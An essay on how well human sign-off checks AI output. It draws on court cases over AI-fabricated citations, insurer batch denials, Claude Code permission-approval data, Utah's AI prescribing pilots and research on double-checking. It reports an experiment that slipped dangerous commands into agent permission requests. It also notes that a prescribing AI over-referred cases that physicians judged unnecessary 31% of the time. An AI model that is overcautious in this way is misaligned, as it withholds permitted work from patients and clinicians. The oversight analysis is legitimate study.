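Judges also give lawyers credit for honesty after an error is discovered. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over one brief but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who files in the local court for colleagues based elsewhere. He had received the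 brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The leniency is understandable, but a lawyer's signature is a very weak check when the brief arrives at the last minute.

Even lawyers who know that a draft is faulty can fail to fix it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version no longer had the quotation marks but still had the false descriptions of the cases, and the defendants had to write to the court again.

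A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for its name, but other fabrications take more work to catch. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony. To catch this, the lawyer would have needed to compare the draft with the trial record.

### Counting failures without a denominator

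Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began the database in April 2025 to find out whether material invented by AI was really a problem for the courts. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An entry normally means a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Some entries record a warning but no penalty.

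Many of these cases involve no professional sign-off. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. People who represent themselves also sign their filings, but no qualified person has to approve what they file. They are more like the café owner using a public chatbot than like her accountant.

Even the 587 can't tell us how often lawyers' review fails, because that would take two numbers:

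failure rate = AI-assisted filings that lawyers signed with invented material in them / all AI-assisted filings that lawyers signed

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers sign, so the failure rate is unknown. Vaquill counted 361 entries involving US lawyers for 2026 up to 12 October. If lawyers signed 100,000 AI-assisted filings in that time, 361 failures would be one in 277. If they signed 5 million, it would be one in about 13,850. The count of failures is also incomplete, because a case enters the database only if somebody notices the invented material and a court writes about it. Successful checks are missing altogether, because a lawyer who finds an invented case before filing leaves no public record.

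For the same reason, a change in the count is hard to interpret. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Lawyers may have checked less carefully, but they were also using AI more, and their opponents had learned to look for invented cases.

The number of cases per quarter has since begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but part of the fall is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, they imply that courts had decided roughly 1,630 of the cases by mid-May, when the database listed only 1,455. Charlotin must then have added the other 175 or so later, and he will probably add more for the recent quarters.

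If better models explain the fall, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than they did in 2023 and have fewer invented citations to miss. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right about invented citations, which opponents can easily expose. We know much less about filings that misdescribe a real case, because someone has to read the case to notice the error.

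### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Health insurance offers a rare record of how long sign-off takes. In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, showing that its doctors used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

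PXDX is much simpler than a language model. It compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it, and picks out mismatches for denial. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee said. A single doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

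Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody loses care. But former Cigna doctors confirmed that they had used it to reject claims quickly. Two Cigna plan members later sued in California, The Hospitalist reported, alleging that the company had failed to review claims properly.

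The cost of careful review explains these speeds better than tired or careless doctors do. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Those denials would have cost more than they saved if processed the usual way, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctors hardly looked. An accounting firm that charges clients $5 for an approved AI answer would have a similar problem, because the fee wouldn't cover the time needed to research the answer.

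A proper review from outside Cigna caught a mistake in one of the denials after an internal review had missed it. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed his medical record and found that the test had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

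Outsiders also brought the *Mata* and *Leiske* errors to light. They were opposing lawyers, who stood to gain from finding a mistake. The café owner has no opponent reading her accountant's advice, so the first outsider to check it might be a labor inspector.

Appeals don't show how many unappealed denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. In its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on the government's Medicare programme, members appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures a congressional committee cited and ProPublica reported. So about 16% of those refusals were overturned (0.2 × 0.8). If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 16% to 96%, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.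 People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true share should be well below 96%. Some reversals may also have followed new evidence rather than corrected a mistake.

### Approving 97% of an AI agent's actions

Software developers who use AI agents may face dozens of approvals a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Over time, such requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. This resembles habituation to a repeated disclaimer and can happen even when people aren't tired.

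Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting a task. Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless. The contrast with plans shows that the same users will object when a decision seems worth their time, although people also reject plans simply because they prefer a different one.

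Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable in most cases.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like approval fatigue building up within hours, though some of it may have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly reached their fiftieth request sooner and so made up more of the later group. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated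 check, so it had an interest in making human approval look poor. Still, even if developers who care about their code refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss more than half.

The 97% also excludes commands that people had stopped reviewing. About 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. The equivalent in an accounting firm would be a manager telling a junior colleague to send out routine answers under the manager's name.

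### Two firms with the same approval rate

In this invented example, two accounting firms each review 1,000 AI drafts and approve 97% of them.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts refused | 27 | 20 |
| Right drafts refused | 3 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong drafts that reach clients | 3 | 80 |

Firm A's reviewers catch 90% of the errors and Firm B's catch 20%, but a manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell which firm's reviewers catch more. An unusually low approval rate could also mean either that the drafts are bad or that the reviewers distrust AI.

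The most direct way to tell the two firms apart is to take a random sample of approved drafts and have someone else research the same questions without seeing the drafts or the first reviewer's decisions. Among 100 approved drafts, the second person should find about eight wrong answers at Firm B and usually none at Firm A. Checking the refused drafts too would show how many good answers the reviewers had turned away. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors would take less work if the errors were planted.

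Records of the time spent and sources opened can show that a review was inadequate, though not that it was good. A reviewer who signs off in 1.2 seconds, for example, can't have checked a state's tip rule. A firm could also look at what reviewers change, since one who never edits a draft, asks the client a question or opens a source is probably adding little.

Compliance, tax and anti-money-laundering teams approve work every day, and many must already have such records. Published figures from them seem scarce, so we don't know whether their reviewers behave more like Firm A's or Firm B's.

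### Sign-off that loosens in stages

If most drafts are good, a firm may not want to pay for full review forever. Two medical pilot programs in Utah start with a doctor approving everything and reduce review as evidence builds up. The state can temporarily relax its licensing rules for a company in return for a safety plan and regular reports.

Nolla Health's newer pilot began on 5 October 2026. Its AI looks at photos of a patient's face and basic health information, then prescribes a cream or other topical treatment for mild to moderate acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that they check only a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial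 intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the middle stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would be about 100 more.

The first stage can reveal a common fault and stop it from reaching patients. It can't rule out a rare one. If the AI gets a share w of prescriptions wrong and the physician catches a share c of those errors, the chance of finding no error in n patients is (1 − cw)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

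highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / (n × c)

| Patients reviewed, no error found | If the physician catches every error | If the physician catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

After 100 patients without an objection from the physician, the AI could still be prescribing wrongly for one patient in 33, or one in 17 if the physician misses half the errors. Fadul says Nolla also tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests should have exposed many faults, but live patients may provide worse photos or less complete histories than the test cases included.

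When review comes after the prescription, it can correct an error but can't prevent it. Reviewing only a weekly sample gives even less protection. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20. If an update made 5% of prescriptions wrong, the first week's sample would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. A fault that affected only one prescription a week would take ten weeks on average to turn up, even if the physician caught every error in the sample. Weekly sampling can therefore quickly detect a large rise in the AI's error rate, but it will probably miss the rare patient whose supposed acne is something else.

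Nolla supplements the physicians' review with weekly patient check-ins, and patients who don't improve go to a clinician. The check-ins can catch an error that looked reasonable on paper, because they provide information that didn't exist when the AI wrote the prescription. An accountant could do something similar by ringing the café a month later to ask what the owner did about the tips.

### What the first Utah pilot found

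Nolla's pilot is too new to have published results, but an earlier one by Doctronic has some. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. According to Healthesystems, the contract requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then to check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, counts this staged review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards.

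Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after the launch, and in April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, at least one physician approved 97% of the renewal recommendations.

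That second figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the extra review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Second physicians would presumably have objected to a few of the approved renewals if they had reviewed some of those too. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

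According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is good news for Doctronic, but it also means that a clinician's approval or refusal doesn't prove whether the AI was right. Two accountants could similarly disagree about whether a shift manager has enough say in hiring to count as a manager.

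The review did find that the AI was too cautious. When it declined to renew a prescription and passed the case to a physician, the physician thought this unnecessary 31% of the time. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would be reasonable, but the 91% describes the AI before the change. A less cautious version could make mistakes that the earlier one avoided, so the physicians would need to repeat the count for the new version.

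The published results give no sign that the physicians stopped a dangerous renewal. In a status update about three months into the pilot, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Either the AI made few serious mistakes or the physicians missed them, and the independent evaluation is a better way to find out which than the approval figures.

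An accounting firm could loosen its own sign-off in stages, but it would need to track the AI's accuracy separately for each kind of question, because a hundred correct answers about filing deadlines are no evidence about tip pools. The firm would have to start over whenever the provider replaced the model, which may happen before it has seen a hundred questions about tips. It should also keep requiring approval in advance when a mistake couldn't be undone. If the accountant discovers a week later that the shift managers weren't entitled to a share of the tips, the owner can still pay the staff what she owes them, but a missed appeal deadline may be final.

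## How a second check changes the first

The accountant can catch errors and still leave the café owner worse protected if his approval persuades her to stop checking for herself. He may also check less, accepting the facts in her question because she ought to know her own café, while she assumes he would have asked if anything were unclear.

### One thousand drafts

In this invented example, an assistant writes 1,000 drafts for businesses, and 100 of them contain a serious error. Users who know that nobody else is checking catch 40% of the errors, so 60 remain. The provider then adds a reviewer.

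| | Reviewer catches | Users catch, of the rest | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | n/a | 40% | 60 |
| Users check as before | 50% | 40% | 30 |
| Users check less | 50% | 10% | 45 |
| Users check less, weaker reviewer | 30% | 10% | 63 |

When users check less, the better reviewer still helps, but only half as much as the provider expected. With the weaker reviewer, more errors remain than if the provider had added no reviewer.

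Let r be the share of errors the reviewer catches, u the share users catch on their own, and v the share they catch once they know about the reviewer. Without sign-off, a share 1 − u of the errors remains. With it, the reviewer misses 1 − r and users then miss 1 − v of those, so sign-off reduces errors only if

(1 − r)(1 − v) < 1 − u

or, rearranged,

r > (u − v) / (1 − v)

If the share of errors that users catch drops from 40% to 10%, the reviewer must catch more than a third of the errors for fewer to remain than before. If users stop checking altogether, v is 0 and the condition becomes r > u. This is the worst case, so a reviewer who catches a larger share of errors than users did alone always leaves fewer errors, however little users continue to check.

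This makes the problem less serious than the last row of the table suggests. An accountant should be better than a café owner at spotting a misstated rule, and few lay users seem to check answers much. But the owner knows more about her staff than the accountant does. Suppose she would notice 60% of the drafts that misdescribe her managers' duties, and he would notice 10%. If his approval makes her skim the reply and her rate falls to 30%, the share of these errors that remains rises from 40% with her check alone to 63% with both (0.9 × 0.7). Sign-off could therefore reduce errors about the law while increasing errors about the facts of the business.

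The calculation also assumes that the two people's mistakes are unrelated. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, points out that this is reasonable for slips that arise in one person's mind, but that a confusing display will probably mislead both checkers. A fluent draft that links to an official page could also mislead both the owner and the accountant. So r must be the reviewer's catch rate on the errors users would miss, which may be well below his rate on all errors.

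It is sensible for users to check somewhat less when a reviewer has signed off. If the reviewer has removed half of the errors, an hour of checking will find only half as many. Users may also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors while trying just as hard, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Sign-off is most likely to backfire when users greatly overestimate the reviewer's ability.

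### Two people watching one machine

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because they share it with others. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that could have revealed its effects. In a simple flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. An automated aid told them when to act, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid was fallible and that their instruments were always right.

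On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either. If two people had each independently caught wrong instructions at that rate, a pair should have followed fewer than two of the six. But the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, so they may have been too busy to help.

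The experiment also casts doubt on general disclaimers, since adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect on errors. Training that explained the mistakes people make with such aids reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it didn't help people notice unannounced events.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey directly measured how often people checked an automated diagnosis against the raw data. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, and each had 144 opportunities to check. People working alone made about 112 full checks, while those who believed a partner shared the task made about 85. On average, at least one member of each pair checked 125 of the diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both members had checked independently at the solo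 rate, they would have covered about 137.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the lost checks did no harm. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), where it did fail, each member of a pair found 25% fewer failures than someone working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, this loss disappeared and pairs did better than individuals. A firm could give its accountants such feedback by planting errors in drafts, but the café owner has nobody to do this for her.

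Adding more reviewers could reduce reliability. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Sagan that assumes each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually become less reliable. This is a reason to be cautious about proposals for many layers of oversight.

### Checking after somebody else

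Sign-off is usually sequential, with the owner reading the reply after the accountant has approved it. The evidence on sequential checks is more encouraging. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search blurry images for a rare letter, a task modelled on breast cancer screening. In the first experiment, neither inspector could see what the other had marked. People who believed they were working in a pair worked as hard as people who worked alone. Individuals found 40% of the letters, while the combined results of two inspectors included 71%.

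In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks from a supposed partner who made no mistakes until the last quarter of the task. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. When the partner's marks stopped, second inspectors found nearly as many of the nine remaining letters as people working alone (3.05 against 3.21), and the teams again did much better than individuals. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate drop in the number found.

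People seem to adjust their effort to their partner's reliability. Cymek describes an earlier experiment on checking documents, the task most like reading a draft. When a highly reliable person had already checked the document, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first checker was less reliable. Other studies have found that people work harder to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation. In that case v would be higher than u, and even a mediocre reviewer would help more than his own catch rate suggests.

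The café owner can compensate only if she knows her accountant is weak. She may learn this by seeing him make mistakes, but most of his misses will look to her like correct answers.

A second check can also get worse without looking any different. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students inspected pictures of circuit boards. Half of them worked after a robot that had marked about 95% of the defects. Of the five defects the robot missed, these students found an average of 3.3, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched almost all of each board and took their time. The researchers suspect that people with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention. An owner could similarly open the Department of Labor's fact sheet after her accountant's approval and read it only for confirmation, so a record of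 opened links would overstate how carefully she checked.

Even so, the robot was worth having. With u at 84% and v at 66%, a first check is useful if it catches more than about 53% of defects, and the robot caught far more than that. The weaker checking by people reduced the team's benefit from the robot but came nowhere near eliminating it.

### Two signatures for one dose

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that this prevents more errors than a single check. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double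 check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses in a simulation caught more errors than one but still missed many.

The best evidence on how a partner changes each person's checking comes from a 2026 trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. Eighty-two nurses at two children's hospitals prepared simulated doses, some with planted errors. They sometimes checked alone and sometimes in pairs. When paired, each nurse had to check everything separately.

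| | One nurse | Two nurses |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% of errors caught | 77.7% |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% (difference not significant) |

Two nurses who each caught 66.3% of errors independently should have caught about 89% between them, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. That implies their catch rate fell from 73% (u in the inequality) to about 58% (v). A second nurse would then have to catch about 36% of the errors the first had missed for the pair to match one nurse checking alone. These nurses apparently checked less carefully because somebody would check after them, as an accountant might if he expects the owner to read the reply carefully. Double checks also took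 about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

On real wards, the second check may not be independent. In *primed* checking, one nurse tells the other what to expect, which can turn the check into a request for agreement. According to *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a rule requiring two signatures led to primed checks that were "performative at best". One nurse saw little point in repeating the process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An AI draft primes the accountant in much the same way, and his approval then primes the owner.

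*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes skipped checks largely to working conditions, such as interruptions and the lack of a second nurse. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. The café owner might also hesitate to question her accountant, even on a point about her own staff. Some hospitals may need fewer double checks, and Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) describes a feasibility study of removing unnecessary ones.

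### "Reviewed by an accountant"

The owner often knows nothing about the review beyond the label on the reply. In the 1,000-draft example, 10% of the drafts were wrong before review. If the reviewer approves every correct draft and catches half of the errors, 5.3% of the approved drafts are still wrong (50 of 950). If he catches 30% of the errors, 7.2% are still wrong (70 of 970). So the label supports raising her confidence from 90% to about 93–95%. If she reads it as a guarantee, her confidence rises much more than the review justifies.

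Experiments on labels give mixed results about how likely that is. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged the reasoning in online comments labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. Average trust was 3.69 for "Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human", 2.93 for "AI" and 2.83 for comments without a source label. The "AI+Human" label is probably the closest to sign-off, and it raised trust by only 0.13 over "AI", a difference that could easily be chance. The order may matter, since trust was higher when the label put the human first.

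*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared true, false and missing labels on financial advice. It tested 20 times whether the labels changed the gap between ratings of expert and AI advice, and one result was significant, which is about what chance would produce. In Schneiders and colleagues' British experiments on legal advice, however, people were more willing to act on lawyers' advice when they knew lawyers had written it.

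These labels all described who produced the text, not whether a professional had approved it. The experiments measured ratings and intentions, so they don't show whether a label makes people check less. A label may also matter less once people have seen the reviewer's work. In a study that Cymek summarises, some second inspectors learned that their partner was highly experienced, but the partner found only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors missed no more flaws than those told nothing about their partner's experience.

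### Giving each person a different job

None of these experiments used AI compliance advice, so three steps in the argument remain untested for such advice: whether users check less when they know a professional will approve the answer, whether reviewers check the facts less because they trust the user to have done so, and whether labeling advice as human-reviewed raises trust by more than the review raises accuracy. A provider could test the first and third by giving volunteers the same drafts, containing planted errors, and telling half of them that an accountant had approved each one. It would then record who opened the sources and who found the errors. To test the second, it could tell some accountants that the client had already confirmed the facts.

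Until someone does this, the loafing research suggests avoiding two people doing the same check. People loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other, and Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that a back-up can either strengthen or obscure accountability. The accountant could take responsibility for the law and the owner for the facts. His note might read, "I have checked the federal and state rules. I have not checked whether your shift managers influence hiring. If they do, don't act on this answer," instead of just "approved". The owner would then have to check something he can't, and she could do it without knowing any law.
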